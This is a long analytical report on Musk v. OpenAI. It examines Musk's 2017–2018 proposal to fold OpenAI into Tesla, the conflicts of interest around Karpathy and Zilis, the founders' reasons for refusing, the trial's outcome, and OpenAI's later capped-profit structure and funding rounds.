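Musk's gifts to OpenAI's leaders also overlapped with his business interests. He offered Sutskever, Brockman and some colleagues Tesla Model 3 cars in July 2017, and OpenAI acknowledged a gift of four Tesla sedans, worth about $250,000, in January 2018. Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) reports his testimony that he paid full price for the cars. If so, Tesla lost nothing. He made the offer months before he proposed the move to Tesla, so it is weak evidence that he was trying to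 influence the founders' decision.

### Autopilot and the hiring of Karpathy

By early 2017 Tesla was using OpenAI's staff. Brockman testified that Musk asked for help with Tesla's self-driving work, and that he, Sutskever, Karpathy and Scott Gray, an engineer, worked on it for several months. "It was pretty clear this was not something we could say no to," he told the court, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, a running log of the trial. He added that he had worried about this kind of request when he joined OpenAI.

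The four people who did work for Tesla were about a tenth of OpenAI's staff, which by Brockman's count numbered around 40 at the start of 2017. They included its chief technology officer and its research director. OpenAI's donors were paying them to work for a charity, and it is unclear whether Tesla paid OpenAI for their time.

Musk was giving OpenAI $5 million a quarter, probably far more than the work cost, and he could have cited this in his defense. But the gifts came from him and his foundation, while the benefit went to Tesla, which was about three-quarters owned by other shareholders. Brockman and OpenAI described this as a problem only after the lawsuit began, when they had a reason to show that Musk never treated OpenAI as independent. Their account is still believable, since Karpathy did move from this work to a job at Tesla.

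Tesla hired Karpathy in June 2017. According to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, Musk testified that he did not ask Karpathy to leave OpenAI and made the offer only after Karpathy said he was leaving. Brockman, however, testified that Musk came to him with "an apology and a confession" and said he had offered Karpathy the job of running Autopilot and Karpathy had accepted.

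Musk's email from June 2017 fits Brockman's version better. Musk wrote that the OpenAI people would want to kill him, "but it had to be done". He would have had little reason to expect anger, or to justify himself, if Karpathy had already told OpenAI that he was leaving. Karpathy may have told only Musk, which would make both accounts partly true. In that case Musk, as co-chair, knew that OpenAI was about to lose one of its best researchers and made Karpathy an offer instead of warning his own colleagues.

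William Savitt, OpenAI's lawyer, suggested to Musk that this breached his fiduciary duties. He also showed the jury an October 2017 email in which Musk told a Neuralink executive that he had "no problem" with pitching jobs to people at OpenAI. "I believe it's a free world," Musk replied, adding that people should have the right to work where they want.

Musk was right that OpenAI's employees, including Karpathy, could work for anyone they liked, because California does not enforce agreements that stop people from joining a competitor. But Savitt was asking about Musk's duty as a director to put the charity's interests ahead of those of his other companies. The email to Neuralink is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account that, in the same month, Musk asked Brockman and Sutskever to promise not to recruit their colleagues away.

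### The advisers

Besides answering to Musk, Karpathy would have gained OpenAI's researchers for his self-driving project if it had followed his advice and joined Tesla. He was open about this, writing that with self-driving "we could sell a lot of cars/trucks". Sutskever and Brockman knew he worked at Tesla and could discount his advice.

Zilis's position was harder for outsiders to judge. She had advised OpenAI since 2016 (Hinchliffe, 2026, *Shivon Zilis was caught between Elon Musk, OpenAI, and motherhood*), and she also worked for Musk. Both sides knew this and found it useful. She testified that Musk and the founders were "kind of bad at speaking together sometimes". Such a go-between does little harm while both sides want the same thing, but by February 2018 Musk was planning a laboratory that would compete with OpenAI.

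That month she asked Musk whether to stay close to OpenAI and how to "do right by you", adding, "Trust game is about to get tricky." Musk wanted her to stay close. He planned to move three or four people to Tesla and expected more to follow without being recruited. They then discussed whom to approach, and she told him there was "some probability you could get Ilya if you wanted him".

These texts are the best evidence of a conflict of interest in the released documents. Musk and Zilis wrote them privately, years before the lawsuit, and Zilis was helping Musk choose which people to take from OpenAI while its leaders still relied on her. The texts show that Musk had a plan to recruit from OpenAI, though he may not have carried it out. He testified in 2026 that he did not think he had seriously recruited anyone from OpenAI for Tesla apart from Karpathy.

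On 25 March Zilis sent Musk a single update that covered OpenAI's fundraising, recruitment for Tesla AI and the progress of Cerebras's chip. Some of this would have been useful to a competitor. But Altman wanted to discuss the fundraising with Musk himself, and later sent him OpenAI's charter and term sheet, so Musk probably learned little from Zilis that he could not have found out by asking.

Zilis recognised the problem. In the March update she told Musk that Altman was willing to have her on the board, and would let her step down if a conflict arose, but feared that others would see her departure as a burned bridge. She suggested staying an "ambiguous advisor" for now. A month later she wrote that an informal advisory board seemed better than the formal one "given potential conflicts". The advisory role spared her a director's legal duties, but she still reported to Musk.

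She later joined OpenAI's board anyway and stayed until 2023, when Musk started his own AI company, xAI. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that she had kept her romantic ties to Musk secret from Altman. At the trial, a lawyer asked whether her loyalties were divided between Musk and OpenAI. She answered that she "had an allegiance to the best outcome for AI for humanity". That avoided the question, because Musk and OpenAI disagreed about how to reach that outcome.

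### The founders' own stake

Altman, Brockman and Sutskever also had a personal stake in the Tesla proposal. Each would have owned about 11 per cent of the B-corp they had discussed with Musk, while at Tesla they would have been employees of a company that other people already owned. In September 2017 Brockman wrote in his private notes, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?", and he feared that Musk's terms would "nuke" "our ability to choose" and "the economics". The judge quoted these lines in her January 2026 order.

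Brockman's notes were about Musk's terms for the B-corp and predate the Tesla proposal, so they do not show that he turned Tesla down for money. In the same month, he and Sutskever told Musk that they would happily give up their equity to work with him. Still, Brockman had considered his own fortune when weighing who should control OpenAI, and a careful board would have wanted independent advice about his interests as well as Musk's.

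### What would a merger have solved?

If OpenAI had become part of Tesla, the two would have shared one employer and one budget and had no reason to compete for staff. Work on Autopilot would have been an ordinary assignment, Karpathy's move would have been an internal transfer, and Zilis's updates would have been routine reports to the chief executive. OpenAI's researchers could also have used Tesla's driving data without raising questions about who owned it.

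Most of these problems had simpler remedies. Tesla could have paid OpenAI for its engineers' time, Musk could have stayed out of any decision that involved both organisations, and each side could have promised not to recruit from the other. A merger would have removed the conflicts mainly because OpenAI would no longer have been a separate organisation. Nobody at the laboratory would then have had a legal duty to put the charity's purpose first.

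The merger also would not have stopped Musk from starting another company. In June 2024 Tesla shareholders sued him for breach of fiduciary duty, alleging that he had diverted Nvidia chips, employees and attention from Tesla to xAI, according to Electrek, an outlet openly hostile to Musk. The allegations closely resemble OpenAI's complaint about 2017, except that Tesla was now the one losing people. OpenAI's researchers might have faced the same problem again as part of Tesla.

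### Would a B-corp subsidiary have helped?

A B-corp owned by Tesla would have slightly eased the conflict of duties. Delaware law requires the directors of a public benefit corporation to balance shareholders' financial interests against the public purpose in its charter and the interests of the people its conduct affects. The subsidiary's directors could therefore have delayed a profitable product on safety grounds without breaking the law.

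But only shareholders can sue to enforce that balance, and in an unlisted company they need at least 2 per cent of the shares. If Tesla had owned the whole subsidiary, nobody else could have sued to defend its purpose. Tesla would also have controlled the board and the budget, so it could have removed a director who put the mission ahead of Tesla's interests, or cut the mission's funding.

The arrangement would have been much stronger if the nonprofit had kept some shares and the right to appoint directors. It is unclear whether Musk or Zilis considered this. In the term sheet that Altman sent Musk in August 2018, OpenAI instead put the nonprofit in charge of a new for-profit company and told investors that the nonprofit directors' duties would "flow exclusively to the Nonprofit". Both designs joined a company to a public mission, but in Tesla's version the commercial owner would have had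 final authority.

### The official reason for Musk's exit

OpenAI announced Musk's departure from its board on 20 February 2018, in a blog post called "OpenAI supporters" that was mostly about new donors. OpenAI wrote that he would "continue to donate and advise", and that his leaving would "eliminate a potential future conflict for Elon" as Tesla became more focused on AI. The next day, Huddleston (2018) reported in *Elon Musk Is Leaving the Board of an AI Safety Group* that Musk was leaving because of potential conflicts with his work at Tesla.

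The explanation was true but incomplete. Musk told OpenAI's staff on the day of the post that he would pursue advanced AI at Tesla, and someone who plans to build a rival laboratory should not help run OpenAI. He kept paying OpenAI's rent, and in November 2018 Altman was still updating him every few weeks.

The conflict already existed. Tesla had borrowed four of OpenAI's people and hired one of them. OpenAI later said that the other founders had privately considered removing Musk from the board in November 2017, partly because he seemed intent on starting a competitor inside Tesla.

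OpenAI also left out the failed talks over the for-profit, the Tesla proposal, and Musk's view that OpenAI was on a path to certain failure. It had good reason to, since it was trying to attract donors. In the post, it thanked Gabe Newell, among other new donors. Nine months later, Musk told Newell that he had lost confidence in OpenAI, but he did not mention a conflict of interest in the lines The Verge quotes.

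Musk's announcement that he was leaving the board did not quite end the conflict either. On 25 March, almost five weeks later, Zilis reminded him that he was "still technically on the board" and suggested he send Altman a one-line resignation, effective from 20 February. He had therefore still been a director of OpenAI when he told her he would try to move three or four of its people to Tesla.

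## Why did the other founders refuse?

Sutskever, Brockman and Altman had no single shared reason for turning Tesla down. Sutskever and Altman sounded surer of their reasons in court in 2026 than they had in private in 2017. The earliest record of the three founders' thinking is in notes Brockman wrote on 6 November 2017, a week or two after Musk appears to have first suggested the move.

### The notes of 6 November 2017

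Brockman testified that he had kept a journal since 2010 and filled it with disorganised thoughts that sometimes contradicted each other, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. This entry fits that description, and many of its lines are fragments. It records parts of a conversation with Altman and Sutskever, then his thoughts after a breakfast with Sutskever, a talk with Zilis and a meeting with Musk. OpenAI and Musk's lawyers each published the parts that suited them, so the notes are better evidence of what the three men preferred than of why.

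The conversation was largely about what to tell Musk. When Altman suggested leaving him free to build something inside Tesla, Brockman asked why they should accept a "similar effort" there. Altman doubted such an effort would work, and he wanted Musk to "stay on board, not go to war". The three discussed both a Tesla laboratory that would compete with OpenAI and Tesla owning OpenAI, and it is not always clear which they meant.

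### Sutskever

By November 2017 Sutskever's objection was fairly mild, and he told the others that he had been more concerned earlier. He still did not want Tesla to be the only strategy or to be "locked into" it, though Brockman's record of the remark breaks off there. A full merger would have left OpenAI with no other strategy, but Tesla could still have been a supplier, a customer or one of several backers. Sutskever leaned towards a B-corp, but said his preferences were not set in stone and that he could "be made happy in the non-profit world".

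Sutskever gave a different reason in court on 11 May 2026, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*. He said a Tesla takeover "would kill a dream" because people who start a company hope it will flourish and do different things, and they give that up when another company absorbs it. He does not seem to have put it that way in the documents released from 2017, but it is believable. WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster* reports that he turned down $6 million a year from Google to join OpenAI, so he had already chosen a small independent laboratory over a rich company once.

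Sutskever is probably the least partisan witness of the three. His stake in OpenAI, worth about $7 billion, gave him a reason to help its defence, and Musk's lawyers tried to have him treated as a hostile witness because of it. But he has been estranged from Altman and Brockman since he helped remove Altman as chief executive in 2023, and his testimony about Altman's honesty was damaging.

He also told the court that Musk's demand for a large share of the B-corp had seemed aggressive because Musk was running several much bigger companies. The same worry applied to the Tesla proposal. In October 2017 Musk put off forming a B-corp to concentrate on the Model 3, yet a few weeks later he proposed that Tesla take on an AI laboratory.

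### Brockman

Brockman was the most clearly opposed, preferring even the nonprofit to Tesla. The last of his three ranked options was for the founders to leave and do "our own thing". If the list is complete, he would rather have started again than work for Musk at Tesla.

In the published extracts he gave no direct reason for this, but he did explain why he thought OpenAI could safely refuse. He said it was in a "great position of power", though one that could disappear very quickly. He expected two coming demonstrations, a robot hand and a program that could play the full five-a-side version of Dota 2, to put OpenAI in a "totally diff world" when it asked for money. He thought extra money would not speed up the work just then, so saying no to Tesla would do little harm for a year or so.

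Brockman also doubted that Musk meant everything he said. Zilis had ruled out using Musk's personal money. If Musk really thought AGI would come first and change everything, Brockman asked himself, "then why not?" It was a fair question, because Musk was offering Tesla shareholders' money for what he described as humanity's most urgent problem.

Pride was also a factor. After Musk told them that donors would never give as much as they needed, Brockman wrote that raising that much would show they could "outperform him even at something he's great at".

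Brockman's testimony in May 2026 was mostly about Musk's behaviour. He recalled that in August 2017 the founders discussed splitting the B-corp's equity equally, and that Musk refused and told them he could start another AI company with one tweet. Geo News' *Musk wanted $80 billion to colonise Mars, helped turn OpenAI 'for profit'* reports that Brockman also said Musk insisted on deciding for himself when to give up control. Brockman was a defendant with shares worth almost $30 billion, and had more at stake than any other witness from OpenAI. But he recorded his low opinion of the Tesla proposal when OpenAI had no shares, in notes he never expected anyone to read.

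### Altman

In 2017 Altman was the most open to some kind of link with Tesla. He said it depended on how "strategically dependent" OpenAI would be, and that he could "imagine a way that works". He was probably not thinking of a merger, since a few lines later he suggested that Musk might get the hardware built inside Tesla, which would have made Tesla a chip supplier to a separate OpenAI.

Altman also let Sutskever and Brockman decide. He told them he cared most that they were motivated and not distracted, and that if the nonprofit would not make them happy, they should all "figure out the b-corp". This was generous and also practical, since Musk would have had little reason to want OpenAI without them.

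In text messages shown to the jury, Musk's chief of staff, Sam Teller, told Altman that Musk "remains very open to you joining the Tesla board as part of this". The messages go further than Zilis's testimony that the seat was "on the table", because they show Teller raising the idea with Altman, though not as a formal offer. Teller added that Musk was committed to a stronger AI team at Tesla however the talks about OpenAI ended, which Altman testified he had read as "a lightweight threat".

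On the stand on 12 May, Altman gave the clearest argument against Tesla that any of the three has made. "Fundamentally, Tesla needs to serve its customers and sell cars," he said, and he did not think OpenAI's leaders could have made sure anyone there acted on its mission, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman denies betraying Elon Musk*. Sutskever and Brockman had made almost the same argument in September 2017, about buying a chip company through Tesla. Altman does not make this argument in the November notes, where he worries about dependence and a fight with Musk.

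Musk's lawyer Steven Molo then accused Altman of lying about Musk's attempt to move OpenAI into Tesla. At his deposition, Altman had said he was not sure about it. He asked to see the earlier part of the transcript for context, and Molo refused, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. The exchange gives little reason to doubt that Musk made the proposal, since his email of 1 February 2018, Teller's texts and Zilis's testimony all support this. But it does make Altman's words from 2017 a better guide to his reasons for refusing than his words from 2026.

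### Control in a company with shareholders

In September 2017 the other founders had objected most strongly to terms that could leave Musk in sole control of AGI. This objection does not clearly apply to Tesla, which was a listed company with a board and thousands of other owners.

| | The B-corp, on Musk's terms of September 2017 | Tesla in early 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Musk's share of the company | Just over half | About 22 per cent |
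| Directors | Musk appoints four and the other founders three | Shareholders elect all of them |
| Who could dismiss Musk as chief executive | At first, only a board he controlled | The board |
| The other founders' formal power | Three votes on the board | None, or one vote if Altman became a director |

Musk would legally have had less power over AGI at Tesla than in the proposed B-corp. Tesla would also have better handled the question of succession, which had alarmed the founders in the B-corp talks. When they asked what would happen to his control if he died, Musk said he had not thought about it much, but that perhaps it should pass to his children. Altman called this a "hair-raising moment", Gold and Delouya reported. At Tesla, his children could have inherited his shares, but the board would have chosen the next chief executive.

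Altman also testified that Musk promised to control the B-corp only in its early days but would not sign a contract saying so, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Musk responded by pointing to Tesla, where his stake has fallen from a majority to about 15 per cent, by Ortutay's account. Tesla is a poor example, though, because he was still running the company after his stake shrank.

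Musk also had a good deal of power at Tesla in early 2018. That January its board approved a very large pay package for him, and in 2024 a Delaware judge ruled that he had controlled the company for the purposes of that deal, with about 22 per cent of the shares. The state's supreme court restored the package in December 2025, ruling that cancelling it was the wrong remedy. His brother Kimbal was also a director. In January 2024 Musk wrote on X that he was uncomfortable making Tesla a leader in AI and robotics without about 25 per cent of the votes. In September 2017 he had given the same figure as the least influence he would be comfortable with on the B-corp's board.

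At Tesla, the other founders would have lost nearly all their power except the ability to leave. Sutskever and Brockman had told Musk that the nonprofit worked partly because Altman acted as a "genuine counterbalance" to him. Musk had answered such worries by saying that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed because they thought a company on track to AGI matters much more than any individual.

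Tesla's board and shareholders could have restrained Musk only if they knew what he was doing. Brockman testified that Musk said, when he left OpenAI, that he would keep his AGI work at Tesla secret because "the shareholders wouldn't like it". Brockman was recalling the conversation eight years later, and he and Musk were opponents in a lawsuit. If his account is accurate, it badly weakens the idea that a listed company would have been a safeguard.

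Both sides feared that Hassabis could use DeepMind to create what Sutskever and Brockman called an "AGI dictatorship", even though DeepMind belonged to a listed company with a board. Neither side could therefore easily argue that a stock market listing was enough protection. Musk could have pointed out that Google's two founders held a majority of Alphabet's votes through special shares, and that he had nothing like that at Tesla. Even so, the objection to one person's control seems to have been reasonable to apply to Tesla, though weaker than it was against the B-corp.

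### Would the staff have gone?

OpenAI wrote in December 2024 that "our team did not want to work at Tesla". It published no survey, letter or email from staff to support this, and "our team" could mean all staff or just the founders.

Some evidence suggests that working under Musk put people off. In OpenAI's early days, Sutskever texted Brockman that Musk might spend half a day a week with them, that the atmosphere could become very stressful, and that it would be hard to stop because he would be paying for everything. Brockman testified that Musk later demanded a list of employees and their contributions, and that five to ten people lost their jobs as a result. OpenAI had only about 40 people at the start of 2017 and 55 by that July. Altman said that ranking researchers this way had demotivated some of the most important ones, and that morale rose when Musk left. He also admitted that the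 departure worried people, some because of the money and some because they thought Musk might take revenge.

Tesla could have given researchers shares, which OpenAI, as a charity, could not. In his email of 31 January 2018, Brockman told Musk that OpenAI was losing people "pretty much only on comp". Karpathy had already moved to Tesla, and Musk expected three or four others to follow, with more after them. Some of the staff might well have gone willingly, but that would not have been enough for a merger, because the people were most of what Tesla would have been acquiring and any of them could have resigned the next day.

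### Doubts about Musk's grasp of AI

In February 2018 Zilis emailed Teller about what the founders thought of Musk. They considered him an "incredible human being", she wrote, but felt he had not gone into AI deeply enough. Saifutdinova, a reporter for the site Oninvest, described the email in a summary of the Financial Times' coverage. Her article is a translation, so Zilis's exact words may have differed.

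Zilis worked for Musk and had no reason to give his chief of staff a made-up criticism of him, so her account is some of the best evidence of the founders' private opinion. It also fits an exchange from February 2016, when Musk told Sutskever he was surprised that AI researchers were taking so long to work out how machines could learn concepts, and that "It doesn't sound super hard." Sutskever replied that concepts were only one of several unsolved problems, and that researchers still lacked key ideas.

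Brockman testified that Musk had called a forerunner of ChatGPT "stupid" and told the researchers working on it that children on the internet could do better. According to Bloomberg's *Brockman Says Musk’s Lack of AI Knowledge Was Concern at OpenAI* (2026), the other founders concluded that Musk lacked the patience to run the company. This would have mattered more at Tesla, because Musk could criticise a project as OpenAI's co-chair and donor but could have cancelled it as Tesla's chief executive.

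By 2017 Musk understood that compute was the constraint, and like the other founders, he thought OpenAI needed billions of dollars. The other founders' refusal does not mean he was wrong about the strategy.

### Brockman's counterproposal

The founders did not argue with Musk about the size of OpenAI's funding problem. By their own account, they told him in November 2017 that they would eventually have to raise $10 billion, and he said this seemed totally impossible. In 2026 Sutskever was still making the founders' argument: "If there's no funding, there is no big computer." He testified that they had discussed "lots of outlandish ideas" for getting one, according to Piedmont Exedra (2026).

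Brockman's reply to Musk on 31 January 2018 came closest to a counterproposal. He wrote that over the next three years OpenAI had to build custom AI hardware, a massive data centre and the best software team in the field. He wanted 100 staff by the end of 2018, 300 by the end of 2019 and 900 by the end of 2020.

He gave no budget, but OpenAI spent about $14 million on pay in 2017, or roughly $260,000 for each of its 55 people. At that rate, 900 people would have cost about $235 million a year, not counting chips, which is eight times everything OpenAI spent in 2017.

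Brockman suggested paying for this with money from the donors and, above all, the investors he had been talking to. He wrote that he and Sutskever could convince reputable people that AGI might arrive within ten years, and that Altman was working on a way to raise money without a public offering.

Brockman then argued that OpenAI's "biggest tool is the moral high ground", and listed what it would have to do to keep it:

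- try its best to remain a nonprofit
- put more effort into safety, and not treat it as a "fig leaf"
- give governments policy advice they could trust, since officials often said that they mistrusted companies
- set an example that kept other laboratories honest and open

Musk himself had told Brockman and Sutskever in September 2017 that it was "absolutely vital" not to lose the moral high ground when they created a for-profit.

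The published parts of Brockman's email contain no argument against Tesla, but a laboratory inside a car company would have struggled with most of that list. It could not have been a nonprofit, and officials who mistrusted advice from companies would have had little reason to trust Tesla, which needed regulators to approve its self-driving cars.

Brockman also disagreed with Musk about racing. He wanted OpenAI to make clear that it would rather lose a close race than destroy the world, and he borrowed the Cold War slogan "better red than dead". Musk saw falling behind Google as the disaster to avoid. In practice the disagreement was small, because OpenAI's plan to grow to more than 20 times its size in four years meant it was still racing.

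The counterproposal's weak point was its legal form, because by Brockman's account the larger sums would come from investors, and a charity had no shares to sell them. The phrase "try our best to remain a non-profit" also allowed for the possibility of failure. Musk had heard in September that the others would continue as a nonprofit, and he had some reason to wonder how long that would last.

### Was it a second bid for control?

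OpenAI's lawyers told the jury that Musk wanted whatever form of control he could get. In her closing argument, Sarah Eddy said the other founders had refused to "turn the keys over to any one person, especially Elon Musk", KTVU reported. William Savitt said outside the court that Musk had tried to take over OpenAI's management and then to absorb it into Tesla, and that he "simply walked away" when he could do neither.

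The order of events supports this. Musk asked for a majority of the B-corp, and within about five weeks of losing that argument he was proposing to fold OpenAI into Tesla, which he already ran. Altman testified that Musk had once demanded 90 per cent of OpenAI, and that either Musk or Teller told him that Musk had "long since decided" to work only on companies he controlled. Musk similarly wrote in an email of 31 January 2018 that he would not stay in a situation where "the perception of my influence and time doesn't match the reality".

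Brockman's notes also contain evidence against the theory. At their meeting in early November, Musk was "super supportive" of the others' attempt to raise money. He said he was happy to give any new backer a fancy title and diminish his own. In January he asked for more credible people on OpenAI's board, who would have made it harder for him to dominate. But in October he had asked for two more board seats for himself.

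In 2018, Musk told both the other founders and Gabe Newell that Tesla offered a better hope of competing with Google. He then kept expanding Tesla's AI work without the other founders.

Musk said little at the trial that bears on the question. Over three days of testimony from 28 April, he said that he had left the board to focus on SpaceX and Tesla, and that a for-profit subsidiary was acceptable as long as it did not "overtake" the nonprofit. He also said that the world had needed a counterpoint to Google, "an open source nonprofit as opposed to a closed source for-profit". *Elon Musk’s courtroom showdown with Sam Altman started this week*, by Delouya, Gold and Maruf, reports these remarks but nothing from him on why he proposed Tesla. In the passage that OpenAI quoted in January 2026 from a filing by Musk's lawyers, they listed "collaborating with an existing company" among the founders'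 ideas but did not name the company.

The Tesla proposal is hard to reconcile with this testimony. Tesla, a for-profit company, would have owned OpenAI's research. According to Robertson (2026), Musk also told the court that a for-profit breaks no promise if it is "in service to the non-profit", a standard Tesla would not have met. The best defence of Musk is that by late 2017 he thought the nonprofit was going to fail, and that a for-profit rival to Google was better than none. That position is coherent, but he did not take it in the lawsuit.

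Musk testified that he began to lose confidence in Altman and Brockman during the 2017 negotiations. That is hard to reconcile with what he did afterwards, when he considered Altman for Tesla's board and wanted the founders to run its AI laboratory. Either his distrust was still mild at that point or it grew later.

Control and the race with Google were probably not separate motives for Musk. Altman testified that Musk wanted total control because he "only trusted himself to make non-obvious decisions" that would turn out to be correct. If that is right, Musk sincerely thought OpenAI would do better under him, and OpenAI's lawyers were describing the same belief in unflattering terms. The founders had good reason to refuse whatever his intentions, because they objected to the power he would have.

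### Did the founders want a company of their own?

Musk's side made the opposite accusation, that Brockman and Altman wanted a for-profit for themselves and needed Musk out of the way. Their best evidence is the same notes from Brockman's journal, in which he wrote that "the true answer is that we want him out". He could not see them turning OpenAI into a for-profit "without a very nasty fight", and he thought Musk could correctly say they had not been honest about still wanting one "just without him". Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers cited the journal when she refused in January 2026 to decide the case without a trial, according to Local News Matters.

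The notes show that Brockman and Sutskever wanted a B-corp, so they did not refuse Tesla simply out of loyalty to the nonprofit. But "we want him out" was neither a settled decision nor a shared one, and they did not remove Musk. Altman said in the same entry that he would prefer to have Musk involved. Sutskever felt that they "morally should not be kicking elon out" and should try to make the nonprofit work. Brockman wrote that converting to a B-corp without Musk would be "wrong" and "pretty morally bankrupt".

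OpenAI says that the preference for a B-corp was no secret, and that Brockman and Sutskever shared their thinking with Musk and his staff. That is hard to reconcile with Brockman's worry about honesty. OpenAI says the two men saw the danger of misleading Musk, so they never gave him the commitment he wanted. This is plausible for November. By the end of January, Musk had been told in writing that investors were keen and that Altman was designing a way to take their money.

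Money is harder to rule out as a motive. Brockman had asked himself that autumn how he could get to $1 billion. In his closing argument, Molo told the jury that Microsoft's later investments had enabled Altman and Brockman to enrich themselves, according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. But by Sutskever and Brockman's own account, money had nearly led them to accept Musk's terms. In their email of 20 September 2017, they admitted that they had let the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions, and said that this was why they had not challenged Musk over control.

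Altman's ambition is another possible motive. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that Molo described him as "fixated" on becoming chief executive of the planned for-profit. In September 2017, Sutskever and Brockman told Altman that they did not understand why the title mattered so much to him and asked how AGI connected to his political goals. Altman told the jury that he had been thinking of running for governor of California. At Tesla he would have led a laboratory under Musk, a smaller job than the one he wanted.

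The terms the founders were willing to accept are better evidence of their motives than what they may have hoped for. OpenAI says the founders came close to accepting Musk's terms in September, and Brockman's first choice in November was a B-corp with an "appropriate control structure". In an email that the jury saw, Altman wrote that he "desperately" wanted things to work with Musk, and he testified that he had been open to letting Musk keep control up to a certain milestone. People who only wanted a company without Musk would not have been open to that. Control seems to have been the main obstacle, and the founders' own prospects seem to have made it easier to hold out.

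### The verdict

The advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted that finding. Neither ruled on why Musk proposed folding OpenAI into Tesla or why the other founders refused, and an appeal would also have to begin with whether he sued in time. His claims were about a charity that later became a profitable business, so even a full ruling on them might not have covered the Tesla proposal in detail.

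Musk does not seem to have changed his mind. When Altman asked Zilis in 2020 how he could repair the relationship, she encouraged him to try but warned him that Musk might say again that OpenAI should have chosen Tesla.

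## How did OpenAI raise the money without Tesla, and which forecasts held?

In January 2018 the founders' main alternative to Tesla was an initial coin offering (ICO). OpenAI wrote in 2026 that they wanted it to raise $10 billion through a for-profit subsidiary. Zilis later called the structure an "instrument to purchase compute in advance", so buyers would presumably have paid for tokens exchangeable for computing time once OpenAI had its data centres. The largest ICO ever, by the blockchain company Block.one, raised roughly $4 billion over about a year.

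According to OpenAI, Musk backed the ICO in mid-January. On 21 January Altman told him that members of the safety team were worried about "possible unintended effects in the future", and that he would ask the whole team for its views the next day. Ten days later Musk refused to support the ICO. He expected "a massive loss of credibility" for everyone associated with it and thought it too good to be true. Brockman replied that this "matches the evolution of our own thinking". He had a reason to agree because he was trying to keep Musk involved, but OpenAI also says that the founders had lost enthusiasm for the idea by then.

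Musk was probably right about the ICO. The messaging company Telegram raised $1.7 billion from a token sale in early 2018. US regulators sued it in 2019 for selling unregistered securities, and in 2020 it agreed to return more than $1.2 billion. OpenAI, which was a charity, would have run the same risk.

### Investments with a ceiling

By late March 2018, Altman was planning to offer investors a capped return. Zilis told Musk that large companies might receive up to 50 times what they put in if OpenAI built something like an AGI that made money. In April she expected a first round within four to six weeks, mostly with Reid Hoffman's money, but it took almost a year. On 6 March 2019, Altman sent Musk a draft announcement and told him that Hoffman and the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla had led the round.

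The draft in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* describes a new "capped-profit" company, OpenAI LP. It employed most of the staff, around 100 people, and the nonprofit's board controlled it. Investors and employees could own stakes in it but agreed in advance to a maximum return, which for the first round was 100 times the investment. Anything above the maximum belonged to the nonprofit. Only a minority of the directors could hold stakes, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

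OpenAI capped first-round investors' returns at 100 times their investment, so $10 billion invested on those terms could have returned up to $1 trillion. It expected to set lower multiples in later rounds. Musk declined Altman's offer of a stake, and on the day of the announcement he asked Altman to "be explicit that I have no financial interest in the for-profit arm".

OpenAI dropped the caps in October 2025, when it became a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. This gave Brockman the B-corp he had ranked first in November 2017. The nonprofit still controls the company, and in January 2026 OpenAI valued the nonprofit's stake at about $130 billion. In the conversion, the nonprofit gave up its claim to all returns above the caps. That claim could have been worth far more than $130 billion if OpenAI built a very profitable AGI, and nothing if it didn't.

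### The funding rounds

Altman told Musk in March 2019 that OpenAI was already discussing a "multi-billion dollar investment", and in April he asked to talk to him about Microsoft. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. The main rounds since then are:

| Date | Main investors | Sum | Valuation of OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | Hoffman, Khosla Ventures | Not given in the announcement | Not given |
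| July 2019 | Microsoft | $1 billion | Not published |
| 2021 | Microsoft | $2 billion | Not published |
| January 2023 | Microsoft | About $10 billion, over several years | About $29 billion |
| October 2024 | Thrive Capital, Microsoft and others | $6.6 billion | $157 billion |
| March 2025 | SoftBank and others | Up to $40 billion | $300 billion |
| March 2026 | Amazon, Nvidia, SoftBank and others | $122 billion | $852 billion |
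| November 2026 | Coatue, T. Rowe Price, SoftBank and others | $15 billion so far | $1.25 trillion |

Microsoft's first three investments total about $13 billion, which fits the late 2025 total in Verdict's *OpenAI closes $122bn funding round at $852bn valuation* (2026). SAN's *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI* puts Microsoft's investment in the partnership at more than $100 billion, which presumably includes data centres that Microsoft built and still owns.

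The March 2026 total overstates the cash OpenAI received. Amazon committed $50 billion, but planned to pay $15 billion first and the other $35 billion only if OpenAI met certain conditions. Amazon and Nvidia also sell computing to OpenAI, so some of their money comes back to them as sales.

In its latest round, OpenAI first sought about $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, but had raised only half that amount by 12 November, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Raises $15B At $1.25 Trillion Valuation*. Two investors told Reuters that the valuation first sought was $1.5 trillion, according to *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026). The round may still reach $20 billion. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) attributed the smaller target to growing doubts about how long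 companies can keep spending so much on AI infrastructure.

OpenAI needs the money because its costs are about twice its revenue. It took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн* gives an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion for the same quarter, excluding $2.6 billion in share-based pay. OpenAI spent about $21 billion in those three months, more than 700 times what the nonprofit spent in all of 2017.

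### Was compute decisive?

Karpathy wrote in January 2018 that compute was necessary for AGI and possibly sufficient. Compute has been necessary for staying at the front of the field. OpenAI said it created the capped-profit company because of the "exponential growth of compute investments", and most of the money it has raised since has gone on chips and data centres.

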